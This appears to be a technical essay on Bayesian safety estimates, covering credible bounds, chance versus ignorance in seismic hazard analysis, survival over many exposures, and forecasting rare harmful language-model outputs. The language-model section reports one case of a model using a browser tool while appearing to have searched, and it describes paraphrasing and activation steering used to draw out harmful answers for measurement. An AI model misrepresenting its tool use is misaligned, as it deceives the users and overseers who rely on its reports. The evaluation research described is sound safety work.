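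The greater danger is that someone will choose the threshold after seeing the posterior. In the heart-attack trial, defensible thresholds ranged from 0.772 to 0.983 and the result was 0.965, so someone could have justified either verdict. The FDA expects companies to specify their success criteria before a trial begins. An operator can keep the whole posterior for later decisions and still commit in advance to the rule for the first decision.

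## Whether chance and ignorance can be told apart

An upper credible bound covers only epistemic uncertainty, the analyst's ignorance of the harm rate θ. Anyone who calculates one must decide which part of the uncertainty is ignorance and which part is chance. The predictive probability averages over both, so it is the same however the analyst divides the uncertainty. Critics of the bound argue that this division depends on how the analyst writes the model, which would make the bound a poor basis for a safety decision.

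### A more detailed model with the same mean

The National Academies panel made this argument in 1997, when it reviewed a procedure that the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) had proposed for earthquake hazard studies. SSHAC wanted analysts to strictly separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to ignorance, and to show users the full spread due to ignorance.

The panel compared two ways to model earthquakes near a site in the eastern United States. In the simple model, earthquakes strike at random across a region, at a constant average rate. The detailed model represents individual faults, whose number, locations, orientations and stresses are uncertain. Geologists know little about these faults, so the extra detail leaves the total uncertainty and the mean hazard about the same. But much of what the simple model treats as chance becomes ignorance in the detailed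 one, and every fractile of the hazard changes, including the median. The panel concluded that anyone who bases decisions on fractiles relies on an "essentially arbitrary choice" of how much ignorance to include. SSHAC had itself called the division between chance and ignorance somewhat arbitrary.

A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an agency runs many sites and wants the harm rate at one of them, about which it knows nothing special. Under a one-rate model, every site has a rate of 0.001. Under a two-rate model, 10% of sites have a rate of 0.01 and the rest have 0.00001, but nobody knows which sites are which. The mean under the two-rate model is

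0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.001,

so the predictive probability is almost the same under both models. The 95% upper bound is 0.001 under the one-rate model and 0.01 under the two-rate model, while the median falls from 0.001 to 0.00001. With a safety limit of 0.002, the site passes on its mean under either model, but on its bound only under the one-rate model.

Still more detail can move the bound the other way, as in the earlier example of the safety valve. Suppose hidden physical conditions determine in advance whether an exposure will cause harm. These conditions arise afresh with each exposure, and they are harmful in one exposure in a thousand. The mean is still 0.001, but the 95% bound on the probability of harm given those conditions is zero.

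*The epistemic and aleatory uncertainties of the ETAS-type models* examines models in which earthquakes trigger further earthquakes. It notes that aleatory variability, the part of the uncertainty attributed to chance, can shrink as modelers add parameters. It also warns that any set of models covers only part of what seismologists don't know, so a study tends to understate their ignorance.

Definitions are also inconsistent in machine learning. *Position* (2025), a paper on agents built from large language models, notes that when a prediction is wrong because no model of the chosen type could represent the truth, the error is epistemic under some definitions and aleatory under others. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), researchers also use "epistemic uncertainty" for several different mathematical quantities. Two analysts who each report an epistemic bound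 may therefore be bounding different quantities.

### De Finetti's theorem

Defenders of the distinction reply that the one-rate and two-rate models express different beliefs about the world. The models give the same probability of one harm, but not of harm on two exposures at the same site. Under the one-rate model that probability is

0.001² = 0.000001,

or 1 in a million. Under the two-rate model it is

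0.1 × 0.01² + 0.9 × 0.00001² ≈ 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. The agency's expectations after a first harm would differ too. Under the one-rate model, the probability of harm on the next exposure would still be 0.001. Under the two-rate model, the site would almost certainly be one of the bad ones, and the probability would be about 0.0099. The line between chance and ignorance thus affects predictions that anyone can check by counting, provided several exposures share a rate.

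Bruno de Finetti proved a general version of this in the 1930s. His theorem concerns sequences of exposures that an analyst judges to be exchangeable, meaning that the order of the outcomes makes no difference to their probability. For example, harm in years 2 and 7 is as probable as harm in years 5 and 6. If the analyst would make the same judgment however long the sequence continued, the analyst's probabilities must have a particular form. They must match those of someone who believes that harm has a fixed long-run frequency θ, doesn't know its value, and treats the exposures as independent once θ is given. The probability of any particular record with k harms in n exposures is then

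P(record) = ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) p(θ) dθ,

where a sum replaces the integral if θ has only a few possible values. Only one distribution p(θ) gives the right probability for every possible record. An analyst who has settled the probabilities of all the records has therefore also settled the distribution over θ, and with it the upper bound.

The theorem also explains why the bound dropped to zero in the model with hidden conditions. Because the conditions arise afresh with each exposure, every record has the same probability under that model as under the one-rate model. Both models must therefore give the long-run frequency the same distribution, with all the probability on 0.001. The zero was a bound on the probability of harm on one exposure given its hidden conditions, not on the long-run frequency.

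| Model | Probability of one harm | Probability of two harms in two exposures at one site | 95% bound on the long-run frequency at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rate for all sites | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 0.001 |
| Hidden conditions that arise afresh | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 0.001 |
| Two rates | 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |

SSHAC had also cited de Finetti's theorem, but the panel dismissed it as irrelevant, objecting that it shows how to combine the two kinds of uncertainty but not how to separate them in practice or how to make a decision once they are separate. The objection is partly right, because the analyst has to judge which exposures are exchangeable before the theorem applies.

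The panel was too quick to treat its two earthquake models as equally valid alternatives. An undiscovered fault near a site will still be there next year, so the fault-based model gives a higher probability to repeated strong shaking at that site than the simple model does. An analyst can't consistently believe both. The panel's argument works best for a single exposure, where each model predicts only the mean. Over many exposures, the models also give different probabilities that a site survives without harm.

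### Stating the experiment first

Marzocchi and Jordan (2014), in *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems*, proposed defining the boundary between chance and ignorance independently of the model. The analyst first describes an experiment, a collection of past and future observations that the analyst judges exchangeable given certain explanatory facts. Aleatory variability is then the frequency of the event in that collection, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of that frequency. Any model, simple or detailed, is an attempt to estimate that same frequency. Observations can show that a model's whole distribution misses the true frequency, an error that Marzocchi and Jordan call ontological.

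In *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis), Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva use coins to show how the choice of experiment matters. Tim has two coins that land heads with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3. Tom has three, with probabilities 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. If someone picks one of the boys at random and then one of his coins at random, the probability of heads is 0.54.

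If someone picks a boy and a coin afresh before every toss, about 54% of a long run of tosses will land heads, and all the uncertainty is chance. If the same unknown boy keeps tossing the same unknown coin, the long-run frequency will be 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.8. With fresh picks, the 95% bound on the frequency is 0.54 and the probability of two heads in a row is 0.29. With a single boy and coin, the bound is 0.8 and the probability is 0.33. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva argue that earthquake hazard resembles the single coin, because analysts expect the same model to be the right one every year.

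The analyst still has to choose the experiment. *A unified probabilistic framework for volcanic hazard and eruption forecasting* (Marzocchi, Selva and Jordan, 2021) describes a yearly record of whether volcanic ash at a site exceeds a given load. If the prevailing winds change with the season, an analyst could instead keep separate records for winters and summers and estimate two frequencies. Both choices are acceptable, but they give different bounds on different quantities.

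For a safety decision, the wording of the limit should determine which experiment to use. If the agency's limit of 0.002 applies to each site separately, the relevant experiment is a long series of exposures at one site, and the 95% bound under the two-rate model is 0.01. If the limit applies to the average over many sites, both that average and its bound are about 0.001 under either model. The disagreement about the line between chance and ignorance then disappears without anyone changing their beliefs about the sites.

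### Whether the data can decide

The record of a single site rarely distinguishes the one-rate model from the two-rate model. Over 50 exposures, the probability of two or more harms is about 0.1% under the one-rate model and 0.9% under the two-rate model. The most likely record has no harms, and its probability is almost the same under both models.

The agency can learn much more from many sites together. Suppose it observes 100 exposures at each of 1,000 independent sites. It can expect about 100 harms in total under either model, so the total doesn't help distinguish them. But it can expect about 5 sites with two or more harms under the one-rate model and about 26 under the two-rate model.

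Musson (2004), in *Objective Validation of Seismic Hazard Source Models*, makes a similar comparison for Britain. Analysts sometimes treat a whole country as one zone in which earthquakes are equally likely everywhere, and attribute any clusters to chance. Musson used such a model to simulate 200 years of British earthquakes above magnitude 4 and compared the result with the real record since 1800. The real earthquakes were visibly more clustered, and a statistical test based on the distances between neighboring earthquakes confirmed this. The single-zone model therefore attributes some variation to chance that reflects real differences between places.

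This kind of test can show that zones are too large, but Musson notes that it can't show that they are too small, so an analyst can't use it to decide when to stop adding detail. It also needs enough earthquakes. Musson could not apply the main test, of where earthquakes occur, to an invented zone covering northern England because it had only nine recorded earthquakes. He compared the number of earthquakes instead, and 925 of 1,000 simulated records contained more than nine. This was a reason to re-examine the model but not enough to reject it.

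For rarer hazards, the data are worse. Marzocchi, Selva and Jordan say a proper test requires a suitable experiment, a hazard model that includes both kinds of uncertainty, and enough independent data. In 2021 they knew of no volcanic hazard model that met all three requirements. Seismologists can partly make up for short records by pooling data from distant sites, but ash falls at several sites around one volcano are not independent.

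Eruptions at Campi Flegrei, a volcano near Naples, are too infrequent for anyone to test a model within a human lifetime. Researchers compared five versions of one model there, which differed in how they represented the spread of ash. At one site, the versions gave inconsistent distributions for the probability of heavy ash fall after an eruption. The researchers inferred that each version probably understated its uncertainty. An upper bound from any one of them could then be too low, even though the experiment was well defined.

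Almost all tests of national hazard models have used only the mean or median, according to *Atti del 42° Convegno Nazionale* (2024), the proceedings of an Italian geophysics conference. A model can fail such a test and still be consistent with the data. Suppose a site has ten harms in 1,000 exposures. If the agency treats the two-rate model's mean of 0.001 as the true rate, the probability of ten or more harms is about one in ten million, so the agency will reject the model. Under the full two-rate model, the probability is about 5%, because the site may be one with the higher rate. Marzocchi and Jordan (2018), in *Experimental concepts for testing probabilistic earthquake forecasting and seismic hazard models*, use de Finetti's theorem to derive tests that take the whole distribution into account.

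### When the label makes a difference

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, give engineers a more practical way to classify uncertainties. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it by collecting more data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. On this definition, the label can change when someone invents a better instrument, even though the hazard stays the same.

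The definition suits decisions that may need revising. For example, the builder in Veneziano's result needs to know only how far new evidence could move the mean during the project. The distinction between chance and ignorance also matters when several events depend on the same unknown, as with the two identical pumps that share an uncertain failure rate. An analyst who treats that uncertainty as independent chance for each pump will underestimate the probability that both fail, whether or not the uncertainty can be reduced.

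PNNL, an American government laboratory, checked a method for assessing safety margins at nuclear plants by asking whether a study's conclusions would hold up if the uncertainties were classified differently. If they hold up, nobody needs to settle the ambiguity. In the example with many sites, the conclusion fails this check when the limit is 0.002, because the 95% bound can pass or fail depending on whether the agency uses one rate or two. With a limit of 0.02, the site passes on both the mean and the bound under either model, so the agency can leave the question open.

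### The dispute among seismologists

In 2005, the journal Earthquake Spectra published opposing views on which curve should represent the hazard at a site. Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer favored fractiles because a fractile lets the engineer choose how confident to be that the true hazard is no higher than the design assumes. Fractiles also depend less on the few extreme branches of a logic tree that can dominate the mean for very rare earthquakes.

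In *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro accepted that a complete study yields a distribution, but argued that the mean is always preferable when a decision requires a single curve. They said the mean is consistent with modern interpretations of probability and with precedents in safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. Roger Musson went further and rejected fractiles altogether, arguing that the mean hazard is the hazard.

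Much of this dispute is about the weights that experts give to the branches. To average the branches by the law of total probability, an analyst needs models that don't overlap and that together cover every possibility. *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)* (Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini, 2023) explains that both conditions are hard to meet together, because adding models makes the tree more complete but raises the risk of counting similar models twice. Seismologists rarely think that any branch is exactly true, so they interpret a weight as the probability that a model is the best available, or the one analysts should use.

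Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva agree with the users of percentiles on this point. They regard the branches as a sample of reasonable models, from which an analyst can infer a distribution for the true frequency. In their view, the weights then no longer have a specific probabilistic meaning, and there is no more reason to represent the distribution by its mean than by its median or mode.

If the weights aren't probabilities, the case for both the mean and an upper bound is weaker. The 95th percentile of the branches then only summarizes the models that experts proposed, and an engineer who uses it can't claim a 95% probability that the true rate is lower. If the inferred distribution does express the analyst's beliefs, the mean has a special role in decisions about a single exposure, because it gives the expected loss. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva are right that the mean may differ from the long-run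 frequency at the site, but that difference doesn't matter for a decision about next year alone.

Hazard studies usually report the mean together with several fractiles, and engineers now mostly design for the mean. The National Academies panel noted in 1997 that many users preferred the median, and SSHAC had attributed that preference to the median's stability. The US nuclear regulator moved from median to mean hazard in its 2007 guidance on design earthquakes for new reactors.

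Some countries have used the median for ordinary buildings. Italy's 2008 building code, for instance, took its values from a national hazard map based on the median. Bommer and Frank Scherbaum have argued for higher fractiles, such as the 85th or 90th. The median is as sensitive as these fractiles to the choice of model, and a change of model can make it less cautious. In the example with many sites, replacing the one-rate model with the two-rate model lowers the median by a factor of 100, even though one site in ten becomes ten times as dangerous.

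## What changes when one unknown rate governs many exposures

When a system runs for many exposures, the same unknown harm rate θ applies to all of them. The chance of getting through all of them without harm depends on the whole posterior for θ, so neither the predictive probability nor the upper credible bound is enough to calculate it. That chance matters most when a single harm would end the program. Civil aviation rules, for example, require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is anticipated during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type.

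### The next thousand exposures

Suppose a system has caused no harm in 1,000 exposures, the prior was uniform, and the operator plans 1,000 more. If θ were known, the chance of no harm in the new exposures would be (1 − θ)^1000. Averaging this over the posterior gives

∫ (1 − θ)^1000 × 1001 × (1 − θ)^1000 dθ = 1001/2001 ≈ 0.50.

Treating the posterior mean of 1/1002 as the true rate gives a probability of no harm in 1,000 exposures of (1001/1002)^1000, or about 0.37, while using the 95% upper bound gives about 0.05.

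Fixing the rate at its mean gives too low a probability of no harm because it ignores the information each further clean exposure would give about θ. The next exposure is harmless with probability 1001/1002. If it is harmless, the clean record grows by one, and the following exposure is harmless with probability 1002/1003. The factors continue up to 2000/2001, and their product simplifies to 1001/2001. With the rate fixed at the mean, every factor would be 1001/1002.

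| Treatment of the harm rate | No harm in the next 1,000 | Four or more harms | Expected number of harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 50% | 6.2% | 1.0 |
| Mean taken as the true rate | 37% | 1.9% | 1.0 |
| 95% bound taken as the true rate | 5% | 35% | 3.0 |

Using the mean rate gives the right expected number of harms, but it overstates the chance of at least one harm (63% instead of 50%) and understates the chance of four or more by a factor of three. It therefore overstates the risk of ruin for an operator who would be ruined by the first harm, and understates it for one who could absorb three harms but not four.

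### Why ignorance does not average out

Let K be the number of harms in N exposures. The variance of K is

N × E[θ(1 − θ)] + N² × Var(θ).

The variance of the number of harms has a term in N, which comes from chance, and a term in N², which comes from ignorance of θ. As N grows, the spread due to chance shrinks relative to the expected number of harms, because lucky and unlucky exposures offset each other. The spread due to ignorance stays proportional to the expected number, because a rate that is higher than expected is higher on every exposure.

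Over the next 1,000 exposures, chance and ignorance of θ each contribute a standard deviation of about one harm. Over a million exposures, the expected number of harms is about 998. Chance contributes a standard deviation of about 32, and ignorance of θ contributes about 997. If θ were known to equal its mean, the operator could expect between about 940 and 1,060 harms with 95% probability. Because θ is unknown, the 95% range is about 25 to 3,700.

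A fleet of identical systems has the same problem. The operator of 10,000 unrelated systems in the earlier example could expect about ten harms from running each once more, with less than a 0.2% chance of more than 20 and about a 0.005% chance of none.

Now suppose the 10,000 systems are copies of one program with a single record of 1,000 clean exposures. The expected number of harms is still about ten, so the expected loss is the same. But the chance of more than 20 harms is now about 13%, almost exactly the probability that θ exceeds 0.002, and adding more copies doesn't reduce it. The chance of no harms is now about 9%.

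### The limits that a mean sets on survival

Strigini and Wright asked how much the mean alone determines about survival, which here means getting through t exposures without harm. If q is the mean of θ, they proved that

(1 − q)^t ≤ P(no harm in t exposures) ≤ 1 − q.

The lower limit follows from Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, the average of its values is at least its value at the average. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The chance of survival, (1 − θ)^t, is convex in θ because it falls steeply at first and then flattens as it approaches zero.

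For example, a system with a known rate of 0.001 survives 1,000 exposures with probability 0.37. If its rate is instead equally likely to be 0 or 0.002, the mean is still 0.001, but the chance of survival is

½ × 1 + ½ × 0.135 ≈ 0.57.

Raising the rate from 0.001 to 0.002 reduces the probability of survival by 23 percentage points, while lowering the rate from 0.001 to zero increases it by 63. The lower limit is reached exactly when θ is known to equal q.

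The upper limit holds because a system can't be more likely to survive t exposures than to survive one, and the probability of surviving one is 1 − q, the posterior average of 1 − θ. The survival probability equals this limit if the posterior puts probability q on the system always failing and 1 − q on it never failing.

For the system with 1,000 clean exposures, the probability of surviving the next 1,000 is between 37% and 99.9%, and the uniform prior gives 50%. Engineers often use a simpler lower limit, 1 − tq, which comes from adding up the mean probabilities of harm. Here that limit is only 0.2%.

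Strigini and Wright conclude that comparing the mean with a limit, as is commonly advised, is cautious when the first failure is catastrophic. But it may exaggerate the risk by orders of magnitude, so an engineer might reject a safe system. If θ is a frequency in continuous time, the lower bound on the probability of no failure by time t becomes exp(−qt). There is no upper bound below 1, because the mean may come almost entirely from a tiny probability of an enormous rate.

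### Rankings that reverse

The mean can also rank two systems wrongly. Strigini and Wright compare a system with a broad posterior, Beta(1.1, 9.9), and one with a narrow posterior, Beta(20, 380). The broad system has a mean of 0.1 and a 95% bound of about 0.27. The narrow system has a mean of 0.05 and a 95% bound of about 0.07, so it looks safer by both measures.

| Demands | Broad system survives | Narrow system survives |
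|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 10 | 47% | 60% |
| 32 | 20.5% | 20.6% |
| 100 | 7% | 1% |

Beyond 32 demands, the broad system is more likely to survive. Its failure probability has about a 7% chance of being below 0.01, which would give it a reasonable chance of lasting 100 demands. The narrow system's failure probability is almost certainly above 0.01. An analyst who treats each mean as the true rate would miss this reversal, because 0.95^t is greater than 0.9^t for every t.

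The difference can be much larger. One of the paper's examples compares a system whose failure probability is known to be 0.0001 with an all-or-nothing system, which either fails on every demand (1% probability) or never fails (99% probability). The table compares them over 1,000 demands.

| Measure | Known rate of 0.0001 | All-or-nothing system | Safer system on this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0001 | 0.01 | Known rate |
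| 95% upper bound | 0.0001 | 0 | All-or-nothing |
| 99.5% upper bound | 0.0001 | 1 | Known rate |
| Chance of no harm | 90.5% | 99% | All-or-nothing |
| Expected harms if operation continues | 0.1 | 10 | Known rate |
| Expected harms if the first one stops operation | 0.095 | 0.01 | All-or-nothing |

The all-or-nothing system has a mean harm rate 100 times as high, but it is only slightly more than a tenth as likely to cause any harm over the 1,000 demands. If operation continues after a harm, however, the all-or-nothing system causes 100 times as many harms on average, because a bad copy fails on all 1,000 demands. Which system is better depends on whether the first harm stops operation.

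The 95% bound agrees with the survival ranking here only because of the numbers chosen. If the all-or-nothing system's chance of certain failure were 6% instead of 1%, its 95% bound would jump from 0 to 1, but it would still be more likely to survive, at 94%. If that chance were 4% and the other system had a known rate of 0.00001, the bound would still be lower for the all-or-nothing system, even though its survival probability would be 96%, compared with 99% for the other system.

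Strigini and Wright show that a lower mean guarantees better survival until the number of demands roughly reaches the ratio of the two means. For the extreme pair that ratio is 100, and the all-or-nothing system becomes safer at the 101st demand. For the two Beta systems the ratio is only 2, so the guarantee covers only about two demands, although the actual reversal comes after 32.

### Claims about a whole service life

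A requirement on the probability of failure per demand is often a substitute for a requirement about a whole service life. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) calculate that a 99% chance of no failure in 100 demands requires a failure probability of at most about 1 in 10,000 per demand. For the same chance over 1,000 demands, it must be at most about 1 in 100,000, and over 10,000 demands, about 1 in a million.

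With a uniform prior on the harm rate and n clean tests, the probability of no harm in the next t exposures is (n + 1)/(n + 1 + t). A 99% chance of no harm over the whole service life therefore requires about 99 clean tests for every exposure in it, or roughly 99,000 tests for a system that will face 1,000 exposures.

Zhao and colleagues therefore propose that assessors estimate the probability that software is perfect, meaning that it will never fail. An assessor who is 99% sure of perfection is at least 99% sure that the software will run without failure for its whole service life, however long that is. For very simple software, Zhao and colleagues consider a claim of probable perfection more believable than a claim of an extremely low but nonzero failure rate, because the designers may have got the program exactly right.

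Evidence for the 99% is hard to find. They suggest looking at earlier programs built by the same process for similar purposes, but an assessor can know only that those programs ran for a long time without failing, not that any of them was perfect. In the earlier example, with half the prior probability on a harm rate of zero, 1,000 clean exposures give at least a 99.9% chance of surviving any number of further exposures. Under the uniform prior, the same record gives only a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. The two analysts disagree about whether the harm rate is exactly zero, and the clean record does little to settle that.

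### Consequences for licensing

Strigini and Wright consider a safety function that must fail on at most 1 in 100,000 demands. A regulator could read this as a limit on the mean of θ, or as a requirement that θ is unlikely to exceed 1 in 100,000. Under either reading, two systems may both qualify, and the one that qualifies by a narrower margin because of its broader posterior may be more likely to complete its life without an accident.

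Regulators and developers still have reasons to prefer the narrow posterior. If the system with the broad posterior has an accident and investigators find that its failure probability was high from the start, the public will blame those who approved it. The paper's example is Ariane 5, a European rocket lost on its first flight because of a design fault that made failure certain. Strigini and Wright suggest that critics would have been much gentler, and might have blamed bad luck, if the cause had been a fault that appears in one launch in a thousand. Yet a development process that usually produces an excellent design and occasionally a hopeless one can have a lower overall chance of an accident than a more predictable process. Strigini and Wright concede that project managers rarely know enough to justify that gamble.

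People also seem to favor predictability intuitively. In experiments, lay people chose between games of chance or between medicines with different risks of side effects. They correctly preferred the better average, but they often chose a narrow distribution even when it gave them a lower probability of winning.

Widening a posterior out of caution can therefore make a safety case look stronger. Suppose a developer and a regulator have agreed on a mean, and the regulator then insists on a wider interval around it in case the developer is overconfident. The wider interval raises the calculated chance of survival. Britton and colleagues warn, for a similar reason, that adding uncertainty around a fixed mean is non-conservative for lognormal failure rates.

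A regulator may still reject a broad posterior. Strigini and Wright describe a system that meets its target for lifetime accident risk but has a 1% chance of being 50 times worse than the target. If the target is 1 in 1,000, there is a 1% chance that the lifetime risk is 5%, which contributes 0.0005 to the overall risk, or half the target. They expect many decision makers to reject such a system, sometimes because they anticipate regret and sometimes because they doubt the distribution itself. A new design may have a broad posterior simply because no assessor can rule out surprises.

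The doubt about the distribution is the better reason. In the extreme pair, the all-or-nothing system has the advantage only if the 1% chance of certain failure is about right. If the true figure is 10%, its chance of survival drops to 90%, slightly below that of the system with the known rate. Where realistic testing is cheap, the regulator can ask for it, since even one demand handled without failure would rule out certain failure.

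The argument for broad posteriors also assumes that operation stops after the first accident. Strigini and Wright note that aircraft may return to service under special precautions, such as an airworthiness directive, and treat this as a new situation that needs a new assessment. That assessment has to happen quickly. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US aviation regulator issued an emergency directive, but the model kept flying until a second one crashed in March 2019. If harms can repeat before anyone intervenes, the expected number of harms, which depends on the posterior mean, matters more.

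### Systems with several unknown rates

The lower limit on survival holds when the analyst uses the mean failure probability of the whole system. It may not hold if the analyst uses the means of separate components, because survival may not be jointly convex in the component failure probabilities.

In the earlier example of two pumps that share one unknown failure probability, using the mean for each pump gives a 0.1% chance of an accident over 1,000 demands. The correct figure is about 0.2%, so using the means now understates the risk. For such redundant pairs, Strigini and Wright prove that the lower limit is guaranteed only if the chance of survival is always below about 0.6, which excludes almost any system an engineer would rely on.

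The guarantee also fails for two components that both have to work if the analyst's uncertainties about them are related. Suppose one component has a failure probability of 0.002 and the other never fails, but nobody knows which is which. Using the mean of 0.001 for each gives a 13.52% probability of surviving 1,000 demands, while the true value is 13.51%. The estimate is only slightly too optimistic here, and the error becomes noticeable only when failure probabilities are high.

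The guarantee holds again when the uncertainties are independent and both components have to work, or when only one component has an uncertain rate and improving that component can't make the system worse. In other cases, the analyst has to use the joint distribution throughout the calculation.

### Forecasting rare behavior in language models

Companies test language models on hundreds or thousands of queries, then release them to users who send billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict from a small test whether a harmful behavior would appear at a much larger scale.

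Their method relies on the fact that a model's answers vary at random, so a query that gets a refusal once may get harmful instructions on another attempt. They call the probability that a given query produces the behavior its elicitation probability. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each one once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

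If each query is a fresh draw from everything users might ask, the differences between queries are a matter of chance, and the single rate that governs the whole deployment is the average elicitation probability. A few very risky queries may account for most of that average, and a small test may miss all of them.

Jones and colleagues estimate the missing part by extrapolation. They convert each elicitation probability p in the test into a score, −log(−log p). For many distributions, extreme value theory predicts that above some point, the logarithm of the share of queries exceeding a score falls linearly with the score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it, so they can use a test of 1,000 queries to make an estimate for the riskiest query in 100,000.

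To check the forecasts, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for simulated deployments of 10,000 or more. Most experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a lognormal distribution to all the test results. The table gives the typical factor by which each forecast missed, converted from average errors on a logarithmic scale.

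| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Lognormal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the deployment | 50 | 250 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 20 | 320 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability, from 1,000 test queries | 6 | 11,000 |

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the lognormal fit. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key term, the typical error was a factor of 1.5.

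These tests drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, so they don't show what happens when users change their behavior. The longest extrapolation was three orders of magnitude, and a line through ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the test. The checks in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) caught three errors in estimates of tail shape, including the use of too few samples, each of which would have produced a publishable false result. After correction, tail shape distinguished four models no better than the mean and the average of the worst 10% did.

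Jones and colleagues also say their forecasts should include uncertainty estimates. Suppose a forecast of one harmful answer per million queries is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The mean rate is then about five per million. Treating that mean as the true rate gives a 99.4% chance of at least one harmful answer in a million queries, but averaging the chances under the two possible rates gives 55%.

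Later work needs fewer samples to measure the individual probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample from the unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Their estimates match those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

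In their tests, a single answer to a request was a poor guide to the risk of harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most probable next word. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording also had a large effect. For one request, the most harmful of 25 paraphrases raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 0.28.

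Angell and colleagues used 30% of the paraphrased requests to predict the worst probabilities among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But a random split would put paraphrases of the same request in both groups, which makes the task easier than predicting what new users will ask.

Other methods estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a small probability into a product of larger ones. A one-in-a-million event could be split into six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. They generate prompts from a specified random distribution, keep those that cause the most severe behavior, and search for worse ones nearby. With as few as 200 evaluations, they could estimate how often a model produces excessively long output.

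In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) shift sampling effort during generation towards partial answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports a standard error of about 1% of the estimate for models that fail on 0.01% to 0.1% of questions.

That precision applies only to the chosen set of prompts or questions. Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates changed substantially with the prompt distribution, and they warn against treating these estimates as rates in actual use. If the chosen prompts differ from what users send, the error affects every exposure in the deployment, and drawing more samples from the same prompts doesn't reduce it.

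In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compared forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave with the rates observed after release. To make the forecasts, they took users' conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehavior. Across several GPT-5-series releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were more accurate for rates that had changed by at least half.

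The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often it used the browser tool as a calculator while appearing to have run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. The team attributes most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments.

An upper credible bound would not have covered that error. If the 1.7 had come from five cases in 300,000 simulated conversations, the 95% bound with a flat prior would have been about 3.5 per 100,000, a tenth of the actual rate. The bound accounts for the limited number of conversations but assumes that the simulation is faithful.

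Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%, yet a deployment of 100 million conversations would produce about ten such failures. After a million clean conversations, the forecast for a deployment 100 times as long depends almost entirely on the prior. A uniform prior gives about a 1% chance of no failure in the next 100 million conversations, while the prior that puts half its weight on a rate of zero gives more than 99.999%.

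## How published estimates compare with the accident record

The predictive probability and the upper credible bound both come from a posterior over the possibilities an analyst considered. Neither includes a failure that nobody modeled, so the same omission can make both wrong.

Suppose a study puts a plant's harm rate at 0.0001 with almost no uncertainty. An analyst who thinks there is a 4% chance that the study missed a failure occurring once in 100 exposures should raise the predictive probability to 0.0005. The 95% bound stays at 0.0001. If the analyst does not consider that a failure may have been missed, both numbers stay at 0.0001 until the analyst revises them in light of experience.

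### What a record can test

A count of harms across many systems tests whether their predictive probabilities are right on average. The expected count is the sum of those probabilities, so 1,000 unrelated systems with a predictive probability of 0.01 each should cause about ten harms if each runs once. If the probabilities were right, the chance of seventeen or more harms would be below 3%, so a count that high would suggest that they were too low. The count doesn't test the width of any posterior, because the chance of harm on one exposure depends only on the posterior mean.

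Upper bounds need a different test. If the posteriors are right, the true rate should exceed the 95% bound for about 5% of systems. That is about five in 100 unrelated systems, and the probability of ten or more is about 3%.

To count these cases, an assessor has to run each system long enough to learn its true harm rate. After 1,000 clean exposures with a uniform prior, the upper credible bound is 0.0030. A system with that true rate would usually cause between 19 and 41 harms in its next 10,000 exposures. The assessor could therefore recognize a rate twice as high as the bound, but not one 20% higher.

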